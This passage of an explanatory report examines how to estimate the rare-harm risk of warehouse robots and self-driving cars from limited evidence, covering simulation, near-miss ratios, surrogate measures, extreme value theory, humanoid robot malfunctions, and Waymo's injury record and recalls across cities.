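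The limit can also be far too low if the staged tests leave out some kinds of entry. Suppose one in ten people who enter crouches beside a jammed robot to free it, and the detector misses 5% of them. At the pilot's average rate of entry, the detector would miss 30 crouching people per million hours, over three times the calculated limit.

Multiplying the two averages can also give a wrong estimate when one cause affects both. If a power cut dims the lights and brings electricians into the work area, people enter more often when the cameras are least able to detect them. The calculation also omits other hazards, such as falling crates, each of which needs its own estimate.

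Guarantees for learned detectors have the same weakness. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained models to warn when a drone was about to crash or a robot arm was about to fail at grasping an object. Their method sets an upper limit on how often the warnings are wrong, but the limit holds only if the training environments are a random sample of those the robot will meet. The limit also includes a margin for chance variation in the training sample. Under the paper's basic formula, that margin is at least 6 percentage points with 1,000 environments and 95% confidence, which is far too wide for rare injuries.

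### Simulating rare cases

Simulators can create dangerous situations much more often than a warehouse does. The statistical method for this, importance sampling, simulates rare cases deliberately and then corrects for having done so. The analyst gives each failure a weight:

weight = how often the case occurs in reality / how often the simulator produced it

Suppose that one person in 10,000 enters the work area at a run, and that the robots fail to stop for one runner in five. The robots then fail in one entry out of 50,000, so an ordinary simulation would need 5 million entries to produce about 100 failures. If the analyst instead makes half of the simulated people run, 1,000 entries produce about as many. Each failure gets a weight of 1/5,000, because runners are 5,000 times as common in the simulation as in reality. Adding up the weights and dividing by 1,000 entries gives the correct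 rate, one in 50,000.

This saves a lot of computing, but the estimate depends on the assumption that one person in 10,000 runs. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and the example pilot's 30 entries are too few to reveal the mistake. Salako and Muhammad note that methods like this typically require a validated simulator or other detailed information.

Engineers can also use simulations to find where failures begin. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) searched in two stages for conditions in which two types of robot arm fail to pick up and place objects. The first stage was 20,000 simulated runs across a wide range of conditions, such as friction, weight and the number of obstacles. The second added 10,000 runs in conditions where one of the arms had succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. The search took less than 14 hours on one workstation and identified four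 kinds of conditions that were difficult for both types of arm.

To estimate from such a search how often the arms would fail in a warehouse, Kim would have to weight the results by how common each condition is there. The arm failed 36% of the time in his second stage, but only because he had chosen borderline conditions. Even the first stage spread its runs evenly across the possible conditions, whereas in a warehouse some conditions are more common than others.

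GS and colleagues add noise to a simulated robot's sensor readings and movements, and repeat the test at different noise levels to find the levels at which the robot stays reliable. They count a run as a failure if the robot breaks a safety limit or doesn't complete its task, so it can't get a good safety result by giving up early.

The same model may perform very differently in different simulators. Kim tested NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, a model that turns images and instructions into movements, after training it further on a standard set of tasks. It succeeded 97.65% of the time on those tasks in one simulator but failed all 68 scenarios in another. Kim attributes the gap to the change of simulator, but the 68 scenarios included deliberately difficult conditions, which may explain part of it. Kim works for a company that develops the testing system, and none of the runs used a physical robot.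 Even so, a gap this large is a good reason to compare a simulator's results with real trials before trusting it.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Researchers can use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, recreate each real trial in the simulator, with the same objects in the same positions. They then estimate

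real success rate ≈ simulated success rate + average of (real result − simulated result)

where the average covers only the trials that they ran both ways.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 92% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 40 trials each run both ways, it succeeds 37 times in simulation and 34 times in reality. The simulated success rate in those trials is 7.5 percentage points too high, so subtracting 7.5 points from 92% gives a corrected estimate of 84.5%.

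The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, but whether it saves trials depends on how well the simulated and real results match in each trial. If the simulator was wrong in three of the 40 trials, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 70 real trials. If it was wrong in five, four times by predicting a success and once by predicting a failure, the correction is still 7.5 points but adds almost no precision. A simulator can have a nearly correct average success rate and still be of little help.

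Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a model trained for a single task and on a general-purpose robot model adapted to several tasks. It reduced the number of hardware trials needed for similar bounds by 20% to 25%. This is useful when someone has to reset the objects by hand for every trial, but most of the trials are still needed. The paper also includes an example in which the simulator differed too much from reality to help.

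The method is also much weaker for rare harm. Suppose engineers recreated 300 real runs and the simulator matched every result. The simulator could still be wrong in up to 1% of runs, so if it predicts a dangerous failure once in 50,000 runs, the real rate could be hundreds of times higher. Running more simulations would not reduce this uncertainty.

### Stopping a comparison early

Operators often need to know whether a new version of their software is better than the old one. According to Badithela and colleagues, researchers typically compare robot policies on only 20 to 30 real trials, which is too few for a reliable conclusion. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when one version is clearly ahead makes false winners more likely. If someone applies an ordinary test with a 5% error rate at ten evenly spaced points during the trials, two equally good versions will appear to differ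 about 19% of the time.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test, meaning one that allows repeated checking, for trials that end in success or failure. A simple sequential test starts with a score of 1. Each time the old and new versions attempt the same task, the test multiplies the score by 1.5 if only the new version succeeds, halves it if only the old version succeeds, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

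If the versions are equally good, the score is as likely to rise by half as to fall by half. It therefore stays the same on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The operator can check after every trial, stop when the score reaches 20 and conclude that the new version is better, with at most a 5% risk of error. If the new version succeeds 95% of the time and the old one 50%, this takes fewer than 20 pairs of trials on average. If the rates are 90% and 70%, it takes about 50 pairs. The operator doesn't need to know the size of the difference in advance. STEP uses a more efficient rule designed to stop nearly as early as possible.

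The example pilot's operator could use such a test to find out whether an update makes the robots drop fewer crates. The test would be almost useless for comparing injury rates, because nearly every pair of runs would end with no injury in either run and the score would stay at 1.

Better statistical methods can also narrow the estimated range for a single robot's success rate. Badithela and colleagues credit Vincent and colleagues with a method that gives optimal ranges for trials that end in success or failure. But after a test with no failures, any method needs more information or a lower confidence level to reduce the upper bound on the failure rate.

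### Assumptions in place of hours

Sceptics reply that these methods mostly replace hours of operation with assumptions that are just as hard to confirm. Cheng and colleagues' study of German motorway traffic supports this for simulations that include people. It found that common models misjudged the probability of rare swerves, and importance sampling requires the probability of exactly such behaviour. A more flexible model that combined up to four bell curves didn't predict rare behaviour any better.

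Cautious predictions can also make a system less useful. Cheng and colleagues used a bell-curve model to predict an area that a car would have only about a one in 10 million chance of leaving, and that area extended into the neighbouring lanes. A self-driving car that kept clear of it would have difficulty driving alongside other cars. Cheng and colleagues suggest combining learned patterns of behaviour with prior knowledge of the rules people follow when they interact. In a warehouse, such a rule might be that staff don't enter an aisle while a warning light is on, but the operator would need evidence that staff follow it.

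The sceptics are right that these methods shift the burden of proof from operating hours to assumptions, but some assumptions are much easier to check than the hours are to accumulate. Decomposition is the most useful of these methods for a small pilot because an operator can count entries in a few weeks. A prior of 90% is much harder to defend because the pilot can barely test it.

| Assumption | How a pilot can check it | What the pilot leaves uncertain |
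|---|---|---|
| The robots are probably very safe | Look for any injury or failure to halt | Whether they injure somebody every 100,000 hours or every million |
| People enter at most 9 times per 1,000 hours | Count entries independently of the robots | Entry rates at other sites |
| Staged tests resemble real entries | Film the 30 entries and compare them with the tests | Kinds of entry that make up less than about 10% of the total |
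| The simulator matches the real robots | Recreate real runs in the simulator | Differences in fewer than 1% of runs, after 300 matching pairs |
| Runs are independent | Compare robots, shifts and software versions | Shared causes of failures too rare to appear |

A pilot can also reveal a large gap between a detector's test results and its performance at work. If the detector missed 5% of the people who entered, there would be a 79% chance of at least one miss in 30 entries. If it missed 0.5%, which is five times the limit from the staged tests, the chance would be only 14%.

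## Do near misses and minor faults predict serious harm?

The example pilot recorded no injuries, so its operator has to judge the danger from lesser events, including three near misses and 40 interventions. If such events preceded injuries in a known proportion, a few thousand hours would be enough to estimate the injury rate, and the sceptics' demand for millions of hours would be much harder to justify. But if serious harm mostly has different causes, the operator could eliminate the need for interventions and still not know how likely a robot is to crush somebody. People who value field learning or better statistics often assume that minor events and serious harm are connected. People in the machine-safety tradition are more doubtful, because they analyse each hazard separately.

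### The accident triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American industrial safety pioneer, proposed that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 that hurt nobody. Safety professionals draw these numbers as a triangle, with near misses at the base. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) traces the idea to Heinrich's analysis of about 50,000 incidents. The data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio. Many safety programmes are also based on the assumption that minor and major accidents have similar causes, so that preventing minor ones should prevent major ones too.

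A study of seven multinational companies, in industries such as mining, shipping and industrial gases, casts doubt on both ideas. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, published by the American Society of Safety Professionals, reports that serious injuries were rarer than minor ones, but that the ratio varied from company to company. The researchers judged that 21% of reported cases had killed or seriously injured somebody, or realistically could if repeated.

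They then compared the causes of 55 such cases with those of 35 cases that had no potential for serious harm. Breakdowns in life-saving policies and programmes explained 42% of the serious group and none of the minor group. Human factors unrelated to those programmes explained 11% of the serious group and 74% of the minor group. The method partly produces this contrast, because the researchers judged both severity and cause from the same written accounts, and a case that involves a life-saving rule will usually look potentially deadly. National statistics avoid this problem and still suggest that the ratio isn't fixed. Over 15 years, the American rate of recordable non-fatal injuries fell by 51%, while the death rate fell by 25.5%.

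Krause, a safety specialist quoted by The Safety Mag, gives the example of two workers with the same bruise, one from falling off a railcar and the other from bumping into somebody in a hallway. The two injuries look identical in the injury log, but only the fall could easily have killed the worker.

Some good evidence for the triangle comes from American mines. Yorio and Moore analysed records from more than 25,000 mining establishments between 2000 and 2012 and found that lesser incidents at a mine in one year were associated with a death there the next year. The association was weaker for less severe incidents, as the triangle implies, but this pattern depended on how the researchers graded severity.

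The mines' records of events without injury also differed from most near-miss logs because they covered events that can easily kill. Mines must report roof falls, fires, unplanned explosions and failures of hoisting equipment even when nobody is hurt. It makes sense that such events predict later deaths, but a log of dropped crates would not be comparable.

The mining study and the seven-company study are compatible. A mine with many incidents may be badly run or have dangerous rock, so counting incidents can help an inspector choose which of thousands of mines to visit. But preventing minor injuries, such as sprained ankles, would not necessarily prevent deaths at that mine.

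The ASSP article's most relevant detail for robots concerns 47 injuries linked to controls such as machine guards, barricades and procedures for isolating equipment from power. All 47 had the potential for serious harm, compared with 70% of the 457 cases in that analysis. A worker who steps past a barrier to free a jammed robot is doing the kind of work these controls cover, and it could be the most dangerous moment of the shift even if the jam is trivial. It would therefore be useful to know how many of the example pilot's 40 interventions involved someone reaching into a robot that still had power.

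### From three near misses to an injury rate

An operator that trusted a fixed ratio could calculate

injury rate = near-miss rate × injuries per near miss

Heinrich's numbers imply 30 injuries of any severity for every 300 near misses, or one in ten. The ratio for crate-moving robots could be very different. The table applies three possible ratios to the example pilot, and the last column assumes the fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year.

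| Assumed injuries per near miss | Estimated injury rate | Range from the near-miss count alone | Injuries a year in the large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | One per 16,700 hours | One per 5,700 to 81,000 hours | 240 |
| 1 in 100 | One per 167,000 hours | One per 57,000 to 808,000 hours | 24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | One per 1.67 million hours | One per 570,000 to 8.1 million hours | 2.4 |

The range in the third column is wide because there were only three near misses. At 95% confidence, that count is compatible with an expected number from 0.6 to 8.8, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 14. The assumed ratio matters more, since it changes the estimate a hundredfold.

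The pilot is too small to estimate the ratio. Three near misses without an injury rule out only ratios above 63%. To rule out a ratio of one in ten, the operator would need 29 near misses without an injury, which would take about 48,000 hours at this rate. By the rule of three, those hours alone would give an upper bound of one injury per 16,000 hours, almost the same as in the first row of the table, so counting the near misses would have added nothing. Near-miss counts are informative only if the ratio comes from another source, such as a larger fleet of similar robots doing similar work.

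### Measuring how close each encounter came

Two people may disagree about whether to log a robot's swinging arm as a near miss. A surrogate measure replaces this judgement with a number for every encounter. Analysts use these numbers, which come mostly from frequent, harmless encounters, to estimate the rate of rare harm. The most common surrogate measure on roads is time to collision, which is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing it. If a person is two metres from a robot and the gap is closing at one metre per second, the time to collision is two seconds.

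Another measure is post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed 56 sources in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and concluded that no single measure is valid everywhere. Basic time to collision works when one car is following another, but crossing paths need a two-dimensional version. Post-encroachment time works well for crossings and pedestrians, but analysts can calculate it only after the encounter, so it can't be used to stop the machine in time.

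For robots that share a workspace with people, *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, 2025) uses the distance between the person and the robot to score the hazard. The minimum safe distance is at least the robot's speed multiplied by its stopping time, so an arm that moves at 1.5 metres per second and takes 0.4 seconds to stop needs at least 60 centimetres. The hazard score is highest within the minimum distance and falls to zero beyond the robot's reach.

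Distance is much less informative for a robot that is meant to touch people, because every contact has a distance of zero. The natural measure for such a robot is the peak force of each contact, which a force-sensing skin like the Gene.01 humanoid's could record. An analyst would then extrapolate from many gentle contacts to the force at which injury begins.

All these measures depend on accurate tracking. Salah and colleagues warn that a system can score well on standard detection tests and still produce tracks too unstable for judging conflicts, for example because it confuses one road user with another. In a warehouse, a similar error could cause the system to record a false near miss or overlook a real one.

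A surrogate should also have similar causes to the harm, and places or machines with more of the surrogate should have more harm. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, take these two tests from earlier research and apply the second to hard braking on about 165,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. In both states, stretches with more hard braking had more police-reported crashes, after allowing for factors such as the type of road. At one motorway junction in California with more than 80 crashes in ten years, drivers braked hard over 70 times as often as on the average Californian motorway.

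However, the relationship was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient linking crashes to the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the logarithm is natural, a road with twice as much hard braking would have about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. The braking data also came from recent months and the crashes from the previous decade, so the study can detect only risks that stay fairly constant, such as a badly designed junction. Hard braking is therefore useful for finding dangerous roads, but applying one state's conversion rate to the other would give badly wrong crash numbers. A ratio of minor events to serious harm would probably be at least as hard to transfer between warehouses.

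### Extrapolating from close calls to contact

Extreme value theory is a way to estimate rare events without assuming a fixed ratio. It works because the most extreme values in many kinds of data follow a predictable pattern. Hydrologists use it to estimate rare floods. Songchitruksa's *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation* applied it to right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights, partly to avoid assuming that risk is the same everywhere.

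The analyst first chooses a threshold u, such as a time to collision of two seconds, and keeps only the encounters that came closer than that. The amounts by which they fell below the threshold should approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Contact happens when the time to collision reaches zero, so

P(contact, given an encounter below the threshold) = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ measures how widely the values are spread and ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. The analyst estimates both from the data. Multiplying this probability by the number of encounters below the threshold gives the expected number of contacts.

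Suppose cameras in a busier warehouse record 100 encounters below two seconds in 5,000 robot-hours, with σ = 0.5 and ξ = −0.2. The bracket is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2, and raising it to the fifth power gives 0.00032. The expected number of contacts is 0.032, or one per 156,000 hours. But if ξ were −0.1, the rate would be one per 8,300 hours, and if it were −0.25, contact would be impossible. With only 100 encounters, the standard error of ξ is about 0.08, which is too large to tell reliably which of these results is right. The estimate from the example pilot would be even less certain, because people entered the robots' work area only 30 times.

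Recent traffic studies show that the method is promising but sensitive to how the data are analysed. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated five junctions in Leeds using a driving model trained on real traffic. They predicted yearly crashes from the simulated conflicts and compared the results with police records. All five predictions fell within the 95% range for the true crash rate when they fitted the distribution separately to each simulated hour and averaged the predictions, but only three did when they pooled the hours first.

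These successes are less impressive because the junctions had so few crashes. One junction had three crashes in three years, so its true rate could have been anywhere from 0.21 to 2.92 a year. Fitting hour by hour predicted 1.79 crashes a year there, and pooling predicted 0.01.

Anowar, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections*, used video of about 141,000 conflicts between pedestrians and vehicles at nine junctions in Dhaka. Their version of the method takes the most extreme value in each traffic-light cycle instead of every value beyond a threshold. Police had recorded 36 daytime pedestrian crashes at these junctions in five years. Seven variants of the model predicted between 0 and 698 crashes, and the variant that fitted the conflict data best came closest, with 41.

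That result depended on a correction; with the standard formula, the same variant predicted 388,392 crashes. People in Dhaka routinely cross through small gaps, so Anowar and colleagues chose a constant to subtract the level of risk they considered normal for the city. The correction is reasonable in principle, because a gap that would signal danger in one city may be routine in another. But they had the crash records and could have adjusted the constant to fit them, so the close match is weak evidence. They also advise other researchers to recalibrate the constant for their own sites. Warehouse staff might similarly pass closer to the robots as they got used to them, which would make the surrogate measure indicate more risk without necessarily causing more injuries.

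Extreme value theory has a deeper problem with robots that have a good halt function. Liu and colleagues also tested simulated cars that follow fixed rules and always keep a safe distance. These cars never crashed, and their closest encounters fell into separate clusters instead of a smooth tail, so the predictions were either zero or invalid. A robot that halts whenever it detects a person would produce a similar record, with most encounters ending at about the same safe distance. An injury would come from a failure to detect someone, and recording more successful stops wouldn't show how often such failures happen. The method is therefore best suited to encounters in which people and machines continually adjust to each other, as in traffic, and poorly suited to a safety function that either works or doesn't.

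### Interventions and disengagements

Disengagements were once the best-known public indicator of how well self-driving cars were doing. California began requiring companies to report them in 2014. The California DMV warned that the last annual reports, which covered more than nine million test miles to November 2025, were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" (*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, 2026). The reports also left out simulation, private roads and cars operating commercially.

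Disengagement counts depend on how cautious the safety drivers are, and they also don't show which takeovers prevented a crash. If a driver grabs the wheel near a cyclist, nobody finds out whether the car would have hit the cyclist. A company can replay the moment in a simulator, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator. Publishing the counts may also give companies a reason to discourage takeovers, which would lower the counts but make the tests more dangerous.

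Under California's replacement for these reports, companies that test cars with a safety driver report collisions, miles travelled and hard braking as well as takeovers in response to system failures. For driverless tests, they report cars that become immobilised instead of takeovers. According to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports, for deployed cars, were due by 30 September. Police can issue notices for traffic violations, and companies must pass these on within 72 hours.

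Hard braking is the closest of these to a surrogate for crashes. The agency's February proposal defined a reportable event as braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour). This definition is much easier to apply consistently than one based on a driver's decision to take over. But it covers only roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour, which leaves out many of the streets where pedestrians are most common.

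Hard braking can also be a sign of good driving, as when a child runs into the road. And a car doesn't brake for an obstacle it fails to detect. The Serve robot that hit a glass bus shelter in Chicago had not detected the wall, so a count of sudden stops would have given no warning of that crash. The seven-company study found that minor and serious injuries differed in their causes. Similarly, braking events mostly reveal hazards that the machine detected in time, so counting them can miss the undetected hazards that cause some of the worst accidents.

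The example pilot's 40 interventions have the same limits. A dropped crate is weak evidence about the risk of a robot hitting a person, but a crate that fell where somebody usually stands is direct evidence that falling loads could hurt someone. The total is a reasonable measure of how much help the robots need. To learn about the risk of injury, the operator has to consider what would have happened in each case if a person had been in the way or if nobody had intervened.

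### The Unitree H1 in the crane

In July 2025, a video spread of an H1 humanoid robot, made by the Chinese company Unitree, malfunctioning in a laboratory. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*, an AI-written summary in an international register of AI incidents, describes the robot thrashing uncontrollably while hanging from a crane. The crane collapsed, and nearby technicians narrowly escaped injury. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) identifies people in the video as staff of REK, a robot-combat company, and says nobody had independently verified the clip.

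Cix Liv of REK, who shared the video, said it happened because "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground" (Dynamic Business). This means the team had started software that moves the whole body while the robot was hanging in the air.

One near miss in an unknown number of test hours is almost useless as a statistic, but it matters because of the energy involved. The H1 is about 1.8 metres tall, and Fox News' *Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* gives its maximum joint torque as 365 pound-feet. At the end of a limb half a metre long, that is a force of about 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 100-kilogram person. One occurrence is enough to conclude that people should stand out of reach, or that the software should not start when the feet carry no weight.

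An H1 in China had also malfunctioned in a separate test in or before May. According to OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), its erratic movements knocked over the controlling computer, and it stopped only when somebody cut the power. Fox News's explanation appears to belong to this earlier event: a tether held the robot by its head, and the balance software responded as if the robot were constantly falling. If both explanations are right, both malfunctions involved balance software running on a robot that something else was holding up, and an engineer who had read about the first could have anticipated the second.

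Ranking events by their outcome can therefore be misleading. In December 2025 a smaller Unitree robot, the G1, kicked an engineer during a motion test, an event that OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) classes as direct physical harm. The kick would rank as worse in a log that records only "injury" or "no injury", but the collapsing crane, which hit nobody, probably could have done more serious harm.

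### A test that could settle the question

The disagreement is mostly about facts, and one large fleet could supply the data. If the fleet of 1,000 robots had near misses as often as the example pilot, it would have about 2,400 a year. Under the three ratios in the table, that would mean 240, 24 or 2.4 injuries, so one year of data would be enough to tell which ratio was closest. If there were 24 injuries, the expected number would lie between about 15 and 36, a far narrower range than the hundredfold difference between the highest and lowest predictions.

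Before anyone counts the injuries, the operator should fix the definition of a near miss, the threshold and the formula, and give its predictions to someone independent. This would prevent the kind of adjustment that was possible in the Dhaka study. The operator should also predict each type of harm separately, such as falls, collisions and dropped loads, because two large errors could cancel out and leave the total correct. A test across many sites could then check whether sites with more near misses of one type later had more injuries of that type.

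Two problems could distort a comparison of near misses and injuries. Staff may report fewer near misses if they fear blame, which is one argument for keeping such reports confidential. Responsible operators also fix the cause of a near miss once they understand it, so the predicted injuries may never happen. The fairest test would therefore compare near misses and injuries under the same version of the robots and software, and start a new count after each important fix.

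Self-driving cars are the most likely place for a first test of whether near misses predict serious harm, since Waymo alone had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. California's new rules will not produce the necessary data by themselves, because they require reports of hard braking during testing but not after deployment, when a fleet drives enough miles to have enough serious crashes to study. Waymo could still do this study with its own records.

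If such tests succeeded, the operator of a small pilot could learn much more from three near misses by using the ratio of near misses to serious injuries from a similar fleet. If most serious injuries instead came from types of failure that had never produced a near miss, operators would have to rely more on staged tests and on limiting how much force their robots can exert.

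## Does a safety record carry over from a pilot to an open environment?

An operator can borrow a ratio of near misses to injuries only from a fleet that resembles its own. Similarly, it can rely on its own pilot record only where conditions resemble those of the pilot, because the record reflects the pilot's robots, site, supervisors and software. Wider deployment usually changes the surroundings, the supervision and the software, often all at once, and each change can make a good record misleading in a different way.

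### Why one site is a poor guide to the next

Suppose the example pilot's operator wants to predict how often its robots will need help in a second warehouse. A simple two-level model separates two sources of variation:

interventions at site i ~ Poisson(λᵢ × Tᵢ)

log λᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

On the first level, site i has its own intervention rate, λᵢ, and its count of interventions over Tᵢ hours varies around that rate by chance. On the second level, the sites' rates vary around a typical value, and τ measures how widely. If τ is zero, all sites have the same rate. A site one standard deviation harder than the typical one needs 65% more interventions per hour if τ is 0.5, and 170% more if τ is 1.

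The pilot gives a good estimate of its own site's rate, 40 interventions in 5,000 hours or 8 per 1,000. But it contains no information about τ, because nobody can estimate a spread from one value. Running the same pilot for ten years would not help. For a given τ, the 95% range for the rate at the next site is about

8 × e^(±1.96 × √(2τ² + 1/40))

where 1/40 allows for chance in the count of 40, and τ² appears twice because both sites may differ from the typical one.

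| Spread between sites (τ) | Range for the next site, interventions per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 to 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 to 33 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 130 |

A second site helps little. With two sites, the 95% range for τ runs from less than half the observed spread to more than 30 times it, while with five sites it runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the spread. An operator that wants to know whether its results will carry over should probably spend 1,000 hours in each of five warehouses instead of 5,000 in one, even though it would see only about eight interventions at each.

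### Waymo's injury record in five areas

Waymo's robotaxis provide the best available test of how much injury rates vary between sites, because the company publishes its driverless mileage for each area. For the period up to June 2026, Waymo compares its rate of crashes that injured anyone, regardless of fault, with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
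|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's own rate varies little between cities, and chance alone could plausibly produce the differences if the cars were equally safe everywhere. This is an encouraging sign that a record can carry over. But the human rates vary more than threefold, so the percentage improvement carries over less well. Applying San Francisco's 90% reduction to the human rate in Los Angeles would have predicted 0.25 injury crashes per million miles there, but the real figure is over three times as high.

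Waymo also chose the five areas, so they are not a random sample. It acknowledges that none of its current cities has appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. τ may be small among cities like these and much larger once the company adds cities with hard winters.

Waymo's safety record stayed stable as its fleet grew. At about 170 million miles, the company reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers and 82% fewer with any injury. The figures were 94% and 82% at 220 million miles, according to Waymo (2026), and are now 95% and 82%. Each total includes the earlier miles, so the three results are not independent, but a clear deterioration in the latest 50 million miles would have begun to show. Raw crash counts can give the impression that safety is getting worse. *Waymo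 triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) describes how crashes in that city tripled as the fleet expanded, while the rate per mile fell.

There is less evidence about more severe crashes. The percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, so the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. For serious injuries, the counts are 3 and 58, and the range is about 85% to 99%. Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles to do so.

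Most of the improvement comes from certain types of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 in the human benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The difference was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where Waymo had 88, about half the benchmark's 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's total. The driver behind is usually a person, so part of Waymo's record depends on how other people drive, and that would change in a new city regardless of the software.

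### Objections to the human benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark from police reports in the counties where it operates. It leaves out motorways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that last assumption, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) avoids the assumption. It is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes of self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They found 64 such crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. The judgements are subjective, but two of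 the three researchers had to agree on each case, and Waymo's own result also shows a lower rate than that of human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of those 64 cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Empty cars must explain some of the fall in injuries, but probably not most of it. Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anybody is on board, and its rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle is also 82% below the benchmark.

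Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Walford summarises an analysis from Hunter College in New York that compares Waymo with that city's professional drivers. In that analysis, Waymo's nationwide rate of serious or fatal crashes is 1.5 times higher than theirs, and its rate in the San Francisco Bay Area is more than three times higher. Professional drivers are a reasonable standard for a taxi service, but this comparison mixes the effect of the driver with the effect of the city. Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so the same driver could have a much worse record after moving from Phoenix to San Francisco.

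An early local record can cover too few miles to show how safe a system is, as Waymo's did in Austin. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate there was 3% higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this figure comes from only about 555,000 miles. Two crashes in that distance are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. After 21 million miles, Waymo's injury crash rate was lower in Austin than anywhere else it operated.

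### Failures that the crash rate did not predict

New failure modes appeared as Waymo's fleet grew, even though its injury rate was low. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, because the software mispredicted how the truck would move while being towed at an odd angle. Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars. It did the same for 672 cars in 2024, after one drove into a utility pole in an alley, and for 1,212 in 2025, after a series of low-speed collisions with gates and chains. Such a recall is usually a software update that the company installs itself.

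On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water and slowed down but drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept it away. By then the fleet had driven more than 220 million miles, but few of them can have been through deep water on fast roads. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off fast roads when flooding was likely.

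Motorway roadworks caused more persistent trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), written by Waymo, describes how one car in Phoenix drove past closure signs into a construction zone on 11 April and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. These 13 events happened on only three dates. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so the events are closer to three independent observations than to 13.

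Waymo restricted motorway driving, updated the software and resumed on 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November its cars had another 11 incidents in closed lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California banned the cars from its motorways, and Waymo withdrew from motorways nationwide and began work on another remedy. The company said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. Waymo's published safety comparison covers only surface streets, so none of these events could have affected it. Even if the comparison is correct, it doesn't show how the cars behave on a motorway at night when workers are on the road.

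A single collision is harder to interpret. NHTSA, the federal regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026. NHTSA records one injury from the event, and Teoh and colleagues describe the injuries as minor. Even a very safe fleet will sometimes hit a pedestrian, so this case alone cannot show whether the cars have a fault, but thirteen cars in construction zones within six weeks clearly can.

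Some failures depend on the size of the fleet. Walford reports that a power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars. Hundreds of stalled cars can block a city's streets for ambulances, but a ten-car pilot would not have revealed this risk, because ten stalled cars would have been only a nuisance.

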